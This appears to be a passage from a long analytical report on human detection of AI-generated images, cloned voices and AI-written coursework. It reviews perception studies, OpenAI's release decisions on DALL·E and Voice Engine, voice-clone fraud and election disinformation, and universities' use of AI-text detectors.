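| Roca and colleagues | Portraits, landscapes and other subjects | more than 12,500 | 62% correct overall |
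| Högemann and colleagues | Landscapes, buildings and interiors, from five generators | 104 | 63.7% of synthetic images identified |
| Pavão | People, from Midjourney v7 | 165 | 51.8% of synthetic and 55.8% of real images identified |
| Das | Early Midjourney, then models released since 2025 | US adults | 71%, then 54% |

Das's comparison for Epoch AI is the only one of these to compare old and new general-purpose generators directly, and it shows a steep decline in detection. If the percentages are overall accuracy on an even mix of real and generated images, from viewers with no bias towards either answer, d′ fell from about 1.1 to 0.2, which means that viewers lost most of their ability to tell the difference. But the wording, that people “identify AI-generated images” 54% of the time, suggests a hit rate. A 54% hit rate is close to chance only if the same people also called about half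 of the real photographs synthetic. Either way, the fall is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in the images.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the experiments, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, and collected 749,828 answers, about 15 from each participant. They built a set of 450 generated pictures and 149 real photographs, sorted by scene complexity into portraits, single full figures, posed groups and candid groups. They also varied how long a picture stayed on the screen. Accuracy depended on scene complexity, viewing time, the type of flaw and whether a person had hand-picked the picture.

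The researchers measured realism by how often people mistake a generated picture for a photograph. Other studies have asked participants whether an image is “photorealistic”, but that measures opinion, and participants can guess which answer the researchers want. The flaws that gave pictures away fell into five groups: anatomical errors such as distorted hands, a plastic sheen, objects that could not work, physically impossible shadows, and scenes that no one familiar with the culture would expect. The generators of 2024 were far from perfect by this measure, since a hit rate of 76% with a false-alarm rate of 26% gives a d′ of 1.35.

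Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found much weaker performance a year later, partly because of how the pictures were chosen. The real photographs came from a large collection of captioned web images. Pavão ran each caption through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic result. Someone trying to fool others would do much the same, so the study is a fair test of a careful faker's output, but not of everything the model makes. Participants averaged 53.8% correct over 233 sessions of 20 pictures, with a d′ of about 0.19. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

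Pavão also found that accuracy was close to chance for quick answers and higher for slower ones, and concluded that careful inspection helps. But participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been better at the task to begin with. Kamali and colleagues controlled the viewing time, so their evidence that time matters is stronger.

### Why newer pictures can be both harder and easier to spot

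The decline in accuracy that Das reports is probably compatible with the face study by Guo and colleagues, in which the oldest generator was the hardest to detect. This is mainly because the two comparisons start from generators of different quality. StyleGAN2, the oldest generator in the face study, was trained to make only faces, and by 2020 it did so well enough that untrained viewers were not far above chance. Early Midjourney was a general tool for making any scene, and its images often contained mistakes, so viewers' accuracy had much more room to fall as later generators improved. The face study also included two generators that work from written prompts, and people found the newer one (GPT-5's) harder to spot than the older one (SD3.5), which is consistent with the decline Das reports.

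Detection accuracy also depends on what an image shows, although studies disagree about how. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers to an online Microsoft quiz in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* and found that people did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Cooke and colleagues had found that faces were harder than landscapes. The two groups used different generators, and a generator that is good at faces may be poor at landscapes. A trend in accuracy measured across several kinds of image can therefore shift when the mix of images changes, even if no generator has improved.

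Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, compared pictures of everyday scenes with pictures of news subjects such as war, disasters and political events. They also tested copies sent two to six times through services that compress images, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook. The 192 participants used good screens and had no time limit. The d′ values come from the percentages in the first round of testing.

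| Pictures | Synthetic images identified | Real photographs identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, original files | 64.9% | 81.7% | 1.28 |
| Everyday scenes, after sharing | 46.9% | 71.6% | 0.49 |
| News-type scenes, original files | 46.2% | 84.2% | 0.91 |
| News-type scenes, after sharing | 23.3% | 79.1% | 0.08 |

After a few rounds of sharing, participants could barely distinguish synthetic news pictures from real ones. The evidence for this decline is convincing because the pictures came from the same collection. The gap between everyday and news scenes is less convincing because Li and colleagues made the news scenes with only two recent generators, but the everyday scenes with a mixture that included much older ones. In the news group, 89% said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they cannot decide, yet the group called about 70% of all the images real. People's descriptions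 of their own caution seem to be a poor guide to how they answer.

Prompts also matter, because a user can ask for a plainer picture than a generator makes by default. Pavão used a “raw” setting that tones down Midjourney's usual style. Högemann and colleagues asked for high-resolution photography and added made-up camera file names to some prompts, but participants often described the newer pictures as “too perfect”. Participants identified only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures, so their average for the other four generators in that study must have been about 72%. With just five pictures from each generator, one or two lucky choices could change those figures considerably, but probably not enough to eliminate the difference.

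Selection can hide progress between generators, because the best pictures from an old generator can be as convincing as the best from a new one. It may have hidden progress in the same way in the surveys of GPT-2's stories. Kamali and colleagues conclude from their results on hand-picking that, as of 2024, somebody still had to choose the good pictures, which limited how far a propagandist could automate a stream of believable ones. If Das's recent figure holds for unselected pictures, that limit has weakened.

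How well people detect generated images depends on the real photographs used for comparison as well as on the generator. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues showed 255 people pairs of pictures of cars and buildings, one real and one from Midjourney. When the real picture showed a futuristic design and the generated one an ordinary design, participants were right only 55% of the time, because they took “futuristic” to mean “artificial”. Högemann and colleagues took their real photographs from the stock-photo sites Unsplash and Pixabay, where pictures are often as polished as generated ones. The face study's photographs favoured StyleGAN2 for a similar reason.

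These caveats don't refute the decline Das found, but the 54% figure describes a particular set of pictures and comparisons. A 2026 portrait made with a careless prompt may still be easy to recognise.

### Election fakes and rival generators

OpenAI's filters matter most for the images that viewers are worst at recognising as synthetic, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that these include political news pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of attempts, or about 65 of 160. ChatGPT and Image Creator both used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 at the time, so two companies offered the same underlying model, each with its own safeguards.

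In August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published a study on whether AI counters election disinformation or contributes to it. AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them* reports that the major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, while image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence for those claims on request. A likely reason is that filters recognise false claims more easily in words. A request for a picture of ballots in a ditch contains no claim, and the same picture could illustrate a novel.

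In October 2026 the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found that only one company had made real safety improvements. The tests measure only whether a generator complies with a request, so they do not show that voters would believe the result. The results are still worrying when combined with the perception studies, because viewers mostly cannot recognize generated pictures.

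OpenAI's controls stop only people who use OpenAI's products. FLUX.1-dev, whose pictures fooled Högemann and colleagues' participants most often, is openly available, and people can run it without any company's permission. Once a rival tool is as realistic and less strict, people determined to make a fake will mostly switch to it when ChatGPT refuses. Refusals still have some value, because many people who make harmful pictures do so on impulse with the most convenient tool, which for a great many of them is ChatGPT. Against the rest, the safeguard is viewers' ability to spot fakes, which OpenAI designed its 2022 limits not to rely on.

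The early restrictions on DALL·E 2 were sensible and had few drawbacks, but they could last only while OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. OpenAI ended the waiting list after about five months, by which time Stable Diffusion had been released. A limit on faces or politics would have lasted longer only if every maker of a comparable generator had adopted it and could enforce it.

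## Cloned voices and OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone within months, but it has been much slower to let people copy voices. On 29 March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, a model that uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read typed text aloud in a closely resembling voice, known as a voice clone. OpenAI explained in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would “preview but not widely release” the model because people could misuse it, a risk that worried it more in an election year.

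### What OpenAI held back

Voice Engine was already in wide use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November 2023. The developer service offered six preset voices, which OpenAI had made from 15-second recordings of professional actors. OpenAI withheld the ability to choose whose voice the model copied.

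Voice Engine needs so little audio because it doesn't have to be retrained for each speaker. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts to predict how different kinds of speakers would say a given text. It generates the cloned speech by diffusion, the method DALL·E 2 uses for pictures, to approximate how the person in the sample would say the words.

A few partners had been testing custom voices since late 2023. One company used them to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. Doctors at a teaching hospital group linked to Brown University used the soundtrack of a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. Partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its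 use.

BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch Voice Engine on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, with prices already set and access for 100 developers. OpenAI postponed the launch, then published the preview three weeks later with no way to sign up.

OpenAI thought any wide release of voice cloning should include a check that the speaker had knowingly offered their voice and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would refuse to imitate. Neither safeguard depends on listeners recognizing a cloned voice. OpenAI also urged banks to phase out voice authentication, in which software confirms a caller's identity by comparing their voice with a stored sample.

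The company cited no listening tests. A study from the previous August had found that people identified 73% of synthetic speech clips. OpenAI was therefore more pessimistic than the published evidence suggested, although that evidence came from an older kind of synthetic speech.

Microsoft also withheld a voice-cloning model, VALL-E 2, in 2024. It described the model as the first of its kind to reach "human parity" on two standard collections of recorded speech, LibriSpeech and VCTK, but had no plans to put it into a product. The model can work from a three-second sample, The Decoder reported, and the researchers were worried that people would imitate voices without the speakers' consent. Parity here refers to benchmark measures such as naturalness and similarity to the speaker, so it doesn't establish that someone trying to detect synthetic speech would fail to notice it.

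ElevenLabs already sold instant voice cloning to the public for as little as $5 a month, and Entrepreneur put the company's valuation at $1.1 billion in January 2024.

### Sounding natural, sounding like someone, and sounding fake

A listener can judge whether a voice sounds natural, whether it sounds like a particular person, and whether a machine produced it. Naturalness is a matter of degree, so researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. The voices people rate as least natural are mostly the ones they call synthetic.

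Recognising a person's voice is a different skill from detecting synthetic speech. Listeners, like witnesses identifying a voice in court, compare what they hear with their memory of one speaker. They allow for some variation, because colds, moods and bad phone lines change how everyone sounds. A clone with roughly the right pitch, accent and manner will fall within that variation, even if its rhythm would give it away to someone listening for a machine. An invented synthetic voice can sound perfectly natural without sounding like any particular person.

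Impersonation fraud depends mostly on whether the victim believes the speaker is who they claim to be. Someone who believes they are talking to their daughter has no reason to wonder whether the voice is synthetic.

### The listening tests

The 73% result comes from *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 529 people listened to English or Mandarin speech. In each language, all the real clips came from one woman, and a model trained on her recordings produced the fakes. About half the participants judged clips one at a time, and they correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips (d′ = 1.07).

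The other participants heard a real and a synthetic voice speak the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time. A d′ of 1.07 predicts only 78% on such pairs. The extra eight points probably come from hearing the same words twice, which makes any oddity in the voice easier to notice. Mai and colleagues point out that someone who receives a suspicious call is unlikely to have a matching recording to compare it with.

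Half the participants had first listened to five labelled deepfakes, which raised their scores by less than four points on a measure that also reflected their confidence. Replaying clips didn't help, and participants gave similar reasons (pauses, tone, intonation) for their wrong and right answers. Mai and colleagues concluded that trying to improve human detection is “unrealistic”, which is a strong claim to base on five training examples.

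Longer training has not worked much better so far. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, had 30 Mandarin speakers judge 297 sentences, listen to about 12 minutes of stories labelled human or AI, and then judge new sentences. Their accuracy barely improved, but their brain activity did change, with responses to human and AI speech differing from about 55 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the ear picks up differences that people have not yet learned to use. That is possible, but the study had no untrained group, so hearing hundreds more sentences might have caused the same change without the training.

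In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested the kind of clone a fraudster could buy. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers and ran separate experiments on identity and detection.

In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of the same person, the median participant answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so participants were not just answering "same" to every pair.

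In the detection experiment, another 300 people judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real clips, a d′ of about 0.73.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the identity result as people taking voice clones “to be the real speaker in 80% of cases”. That is a fair summary, but these listeners were comparing short clips of strangers. The target of a scam usually knows the real voice far better, which should make a clone easier to detect, although fear or hurry may make it harder.

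Barrington and colleagues also found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. They suggest that anyone who suspects a clone should keep the caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but participants in the experiment only listened to recordings and never spoke to a clone.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices that copy no one in particular. They took their real speakers from VCTK, one of the two speech collections on which Microsoft had claimed human parity, and made all the synthetic voices with ElevenLabs in 2024. Each experiment had 50 British listeners.

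When the real voices were mixed with generic AI voices, listeners called 81% of the real voices and 41% of the generic ones human. A separate group heard the same real voices mixed with clones, and called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. That group's average d′ was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. So a cheap commercial tool was already producing voices that people could hardly tell from recordings, and Microsoft's decision not to release VALL-E 2 withheld little that the public couldn't get elsewhere.

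The real recordings were identical in the two experiments, yet they seemed less human alongside good clones. The same effect may be occurring outside the laboratory, which would help explain why players of Müller and Choong's listening game had grown more suspicious of real speech by 2026.

A third group heard all three kinds of voice together and judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. (The published d′ for generic voices in this experiment is 2.93, which looks like a mistake because those percentages imply about 0.9.) Clones were not hyperrealistic on average, though listeners rated some clones as more real than the people they copied.

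| Test | Synthetic voices | Synthetic clips identified | Real clips identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Older model, one speaker per language | 73% | 68% | 1.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 61% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs generic voices | 59% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial services, 2026 game | 61% | 64% | 0.65 |

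The two studies of ElevenLabs clones disagree a good deal, probably because the researchers prepared the recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and the synthetic voices, and regenerated clips with obvious faults. This editing also removed clues. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the six clips that every participant got right were all real, and they contained mouth clicks, background noise and many “ums” and “ahs”. The higher figure is probably the better guide to unedited speech, and the lower one to a short scripted message that someone has cleaned up before sending.

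The best recent score comes from an experiment in Korea by Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026), reviewed by Ramos, in which 36 native Korean speakers identified the type of voice in 75.4% of trials. With so few listeners, the true average could plausibly be between about 59% and 87%. Ramos does not name the voice generator. The generator probably matters more than the language, since Mai and colleagues found no reliable difference in detection between English and Mandarin.

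The worst result comes from a study of scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote openings for four scams, such as a warning about bank fraud, and had both people and generic AI voices read them with the same pauses and filler words. Twenty-two listeners classified 16 clips and got only 37.5% right. Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ of about zero, but half the clips were synthetic, so that accuracy implies roughly −0.6. If so, listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They may have taken the AI voices' scripted hesitations as signs of a human speaker and found the human readers stilted. The experiment used only two human readers and two AI voices, so the result could easily have been different with other voices.

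### Whether voices are still easier to judge than pictures

For years people were better at detecting synthetic voices than synthetic images, as they were in Diel and colleagues' pooled averages. Ramos attributes this to subtle flaws in the timing, pitch and rhythm of synthetic speech.

The choice of generators probably explains as much of the difference between the face and speech results. Face studies often used StyleGAN2, which was already very good by 2020, while speech studies used systems that still sounded slightly mechanical. Mai and colleagues acknowledged using an older method.

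*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy in many earlier tests of voice clones between 60% and 80%. People now score at or below the bottom of that range on good commercial clones, with d′ between about 0.1 and 0.7. That is no better than they do with many recent images, so the advantage of voices over images has mostly gone for the clones that matter most.

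People can still often detect speech from weaker systems. In the 2026 listening game, which covered 138 speech generators, players caught about 75% of fakes from older types of system and about 65% from commercial services and the newest open models combined. The average for all synthetic speech therefore overstates how well people detect the tools a fraudster would likely choose. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that unaided listening is unreliable.

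### The Biden robocall and voice-clone fraud

In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire are thought to have received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call, and that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. The penalties were $6 million for Kramer and $1 million for Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

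In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use one generally need the recipient's prior consent, whether or not the recipient can tell that the voice is synthetic. The ruling lets regulators punish mass callers who can be traced, but it will not deter many criminals, since defrauding people was already illegal.

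Voters also had some protection that victims of private fraud lack. Nearly everyone knew Biden's voice, and a candidate is unlikely to tell supporters to stay home, so the message was suspicious however good the clone. A request for money from a colleague or relative can be ordinary.

Mai and colleagues describe two early cases of fraud with cloned voices. In 2019 the chief executive of a UK firm sent €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier after a call from what sounded like his manager. The following year a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The caller asked for $35 million, and the manager transferred $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. Knowing a voice evidently doesn't always protect people from being fooled, but cases like these don't show how often people recognise a clone and hang up.

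Reliable totals for voice-clone fraud are hard to find, partly because victims can misidentify the voice. Someone who never realises it was synthetic will report an ordinary impersonation scam, and someone fooled by a human mimic may blame AI. BGR repeats a claim that voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, but even if that is right, a new crime can double in a year and still be rare.

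### How the decision fared

OpenAI never gave Voice Engine a general release under that name. BGR reported that the company was still testing it with a small group of partners in May 2025. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4o's broader abilities appeared to have replaced it, and at the time developers using OpenAI's newer speech models could choose only from preset voices. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) quotes an email from the company withdrawing its legacy "tts" models, which Voice Engine probably powered, so OpenAI may now be retiring the last of it.

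Some customers did get access to voice cloning. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced “broader access” to Custom Voices, which OpenAI was offering to businesses that wanted a distinctive voice for their brand. By late October 2026, OpenAI let any developer create a voice from a written description but still reserved cloning from a recording for “eligible customers”. The speaker must also record a set sentence giving consent, and the service rejects the request if the voice in that recording does not match the sample. OpenAI had called for this kind of check in 2024.

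Rivals have been less restrictive. Google's cloning feature, released in September 2026, needs 30 seconds of audio and includes a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). xAI's *Custom Voices* offers customers 30 free clones, each from a clip of up to two minutes, and its instructions include no step for confirming the speaker's consent. The service is available throughout the United States except in Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data. There are also free tools, such as GPT-SoVITS, an open-source program that needs little computing power and that Yang and colleagues used to make their clones.

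Like ChatGPT's refusals to make certain pictures, OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine probably prevented some casual harm but did little to reduce organised fraud, because criminals could buy convincing clones cheaply elsewhere. It also burdened people with legitimate uses, including patients losing their speech, who had to rely on a small pilot programme or go to another company.

Later evidence has supported OpenAI's doubts about people's ability to detect cloned voices. The listening tests are less relevant to its advice to banks, since voice authentication depends on software rather than a person's ear. Software that detects synthetic speech, like software that detects fake video, struggles with unfamiliar fakes, so a bank that kept voice authentication and added a detector would be least protected against the latest clones. The detectors in Mai and colleagues' study separated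 real from synthetic speech perfectly when the clips resembled their training data, but did worse than guessing on other clips. The detector in the 2026 listening game was right about 94.5% of the time overall but only 84% on the newest family of open models.

Some institutions seem to have kept using voice authentication anyway. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial firms still accepted a voiceprint as authorisation to move large sums. One executive's remark doesn't establish how common this was, and some banks may well have dropped the method or added other checks since. OpenAI could not force them to. Its advice to stop relying on voice authentication was still probably the most useful part of the announcement, because a bank that follows it is protected against clones made with any company's tools, including those that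 anyone can download.

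## AI-written coursework and the judgement of markers

Schools and universities treated essays as proof of what students knew, which became a problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They already banned students from handing in other people's work, and many extended the ban to chatbot text. They expected teachers and markers to notice when students broke it.

### A rule that relies on teachers

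The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's exam boards, states in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) that teachers “must only accept work for qualification assessments which is the students’ own”. Students may consult a chatbot if they acknowledge it, but they get no credit for anything it wrote. Most school exams take place under supervision, so the rule matters mainly for coursework. Penalties range from a warning to disqualification, and the boards can also punish staff who fail to check suspect work.

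According to JCQ, spotting AI misuse takes “the same skills and observation techniques teachers are already using”. Its guidance lists 16 possible signs, including American spellings, references that nobody can find, several conclusions in one essay, and typed work from a student who normally writes by hand. It describes teachers as “best placed” to judge whether work is authentic, because they know their students.

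Teachers may plausibly be better at spotting AI-written coursework than readers in detection tests, because they can compare an essay with what the same student writes in class. In OpenAI's 2020 test, readers barely beat chance at recognising GPT-3's news articles, but they knew nothing about the supposed writers. In one case that JCQ describes, an A-level history teacher noticed that parts of two students' coursework did not match the rest of it or their usual style, and both students admitted using ChatGPT. JCQ's list covers only solved cases, so it doesn't show how many such essays teachers miss.

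### The Reading test

University markers often lack this advantage, because many universities mark anonymously. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested such markers without telling them. In the summer of 2023, with the university's permission, they created 33 fictitious students at the University of Reading and entered them for at-home exams in five psychology modules. GPT-4 wrote all 63 of their submissions, about 5% of the total. The researchers gave it each exam question, removed any reference list from the answer, and changed almost nothing else. A student who took some care would presumably have been harder to catch.

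Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were sets of short answers, and none of the 17 AI-written essays was flagged. With so few submissions, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

The AI submissions that escaped notice scored on average just over half a degree class higher than the real students' work. The exception was the only final-year module, where they did worse than most students, but it had just three AI submissions.

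The department had advised markers to be wary of answers that seemed “too good to be true”, but this advice would have worked badly. Although only 16% of real submissions beat the median AI grade in their module, there were about 180 of them, compared with roughly 30 AI submissions that did so. A marker who suspected every answer of that quality would have suspected a real student about six times out of seven.

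Scarfe and colleagues describe the other 94% as undetected, which may be a slight overstatement. Reporting a student takes effort and evidence, so a marker with only a hunch may not do it. Some markers said afterwards that they had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones. But a policy that depends on markers to report AI use fails just as badly if they notice it and say nothing.

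### Why warned judges do better

The Reading markers all knew about ChatGPT, which was in the news every day, but nobody had told them that some of the work they were marking was AI-written. Participants in a laboratory study know that fakes are present and only have to find them, whereas a marker has to judge the quality of each answer, has hundreds more to read, and must be ready to defend any accusation.

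The closest laboratory comparison is Fiedler and Döpke (2025), summarised by Ramos, in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German theses and other academic writing. The lecturers identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.53. They caught AI text nine times as often as the Reading markers did, but they also called 36% of the human texts AI, which is too many for a marker to act on in a real class.

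The two results are compatible. If lecturers with the same d′ as Fiedler and Döpke's flagged only 2% of honest work, they would catch about 6% of AI work, the share caught at Reading. The Reading markers may therefore have been just as good at telling AI work from students' own, but much less willing to accuse anyone. The field test can't confirm this because nobody knows which of the 1,134 real submissions students had written unaided, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

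Other controlled studies have produced similar or worse scores. In a study by Šindlerová and colleagues (2026), also in Ramos's review, 60 trainee teachers judged essays written to resemble the work of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time. Classroom experience does not seem to solve the problem. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Jansen, Köller and colleagues, 2024) found that neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could pick out ChatGPT's texts among student essays.

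In *DEDICAITE*, scholars correctly identified 72% of human texts and 58% of ChatGPT's. Instructions on what to look for made no significant difference overall. Scholars outside the humanities scored 75% with instructions and 59% without, but a difference that appears in only one subgroup may be due to chance.

Goodman and colleagues (2025) found that two raters of physical therapy applications recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that 17 members of a medical school admissions committee did much worse on a similar task, identifying the author of a personal statement correctly 56% of the time.

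The two raters may have succeeded because the AI statements resembled one another, as a chatbot's answers to similar requests tend to. Scarfe and colleagues limited the number of AI submissions partly because they worried about such resemblance. The raters may also have had unusual experience, like the frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study. The result suggests that some people can identify AI writing well in some conditions, but it is a poor guide to what a university can expect from its staff.

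### What false accusations cost

In a survey of 1,054 UK undergraduates reported by LBC (2026), a British radio station, 12% said they had included AI-generated text in assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. In a class of 200, that would be 24 students. Markers as accurate as Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers would catch about 14 of them and wrongly accuse about 63 other students, so fewer than one accusation in five would be correct. Some students probably won't admit to using AI text, but even if the true share were 30%, false accusations would outnumber correct ones.

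A student also has more trouble answering this kind of accusation than a charge of plagiarism. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, points out that plagiarism leaves a source with a date, which a hearing can examine, and AI text does not. (Goldbach spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools.)

JCQ describes a case in which a GCSE examiner noticed American spellings and surprisingly sophisticated ideas in a religious studies script. A detector gave the script a high probability of being AI-written. The student denied using AI but lost all the marks for that paper. It later emerged that the school had left the internet switched on in the student's word processor, and that the marks were out of line with the student's earlier work. The exam board was therefore probably right, though an able student who had learned American spelling might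 have produced a similar script.

In the survey that LBC reported, 42% of students said fear of being accused put them off using AI, so the rule may deter people even where markers detect little. The fear presumably also deters some uses that are allowed.

### Automated detectors

Many institutions turned to detection software, and the early products were poor. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its detector, which caught only 26% of AI text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, first claimed to catch 97% with fewer than one false alarm in 100, then acknowledged that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The test is too old to be more than weak evidence about today's best detectors, but it explains much of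 the distrust of detection software.

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, measured false positives (human-written texts that a detector flags) and false negatives (AI texts that it misses). The user of a detector chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages written before 2020, too early for a chatbot to have produced them, and had four recent models each write a counterpart to every passage. The ranges below cover six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels.

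| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.75% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa (open-source, trained on GPT-2's output) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

The three commercial products were far more accurate than any group of teachers or lecturers in the controlled studies. In the class of 200, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest work would accuse about one innocent student instead of 63. Pangram also remained accurate when the researchers ran AI text through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were less reliable.

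These figures probably overstate how well the software would work for marking. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test passages themselves, which a university cannot do. The six genres did not include student essays, and students often hand in a mixture of their own writing and a model's, which is much harder to classify than text from a single author. Jabarian and Imas advise schools to set a strict limit on false positives and accept that they will miss more AI text.

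Small error rates also add up in a large institution. Washington State University's detector checked 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn term of 2024. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which quotes the university's memo, a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags. Even at 0.5% there could have been about 740. These estimates are slightly too high, because only human-written work can be wrongly flagged. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended with the student found "not responsible", because the detector's score was the only evidence.

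Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Vanderbilt had switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after estimating that it might have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. Yale has disabled the feature, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer one. By October 2026, AFP had reported on the wider trend in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

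Universities have therefore been giving up detectors while the best ones were becoming good. Cornell's view that detectors are unlikely to provide “a workable solution” looks too pessimistic for essays that a model wrote from start to finish. Dropping them still seems reasonable where a score could lead straight to a hearing, since a student cannot question the basis for a score. Turnitin tells universities not to act against a student on its score alone. A university could still use a good detector to decide which students to talk to.

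### Changing the assessment

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has advised universities to rely less on detection of any kind. It first published guidance on the subject in November 2023, according to its *Gen AI and learning assurance*, and every Australian provider had submitted an action plan by July 2024. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), which TEQSA commissioned, describes detecting AI use with certainty as “all but impossible”. The Chicago figures don't contradict this, because even a very low error rate leaves some doubt about each accused student.

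Lodge and colleagues say that an assessment should do one of three things:

- permit AI within set limits, on the understanding that students who may use it for part of a task can usually use it for all of it;
- test something for which AI makes no difference;
- prevent unauthorised use through direct supervision.

The guidance is not binding, and universities also have to decide where to put the supervised work. Some require at least one secure task in every subject, such as an oral presentation or an in-class test, and students cannot pass the subject without it. This is quick to introduce, but it depends on dozens of separate tasks all being secure, and it may push universities back towards exams that test a narrow range of skills. Other universities plan security across a whole degree. This needs fewer supervised tasks but much more coordination between teachers, and it suits a medical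 degree better than one where students choose most of their subjects. Others combine the two approaches.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, moved in the same direction a year later. In November 2026 it published research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, drawing on 244 staff and 91 students. The research found that many assessments were unsupervised and that students could use AI to complete them to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) also reports some students' frustration that universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. The regulator now expects "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026).

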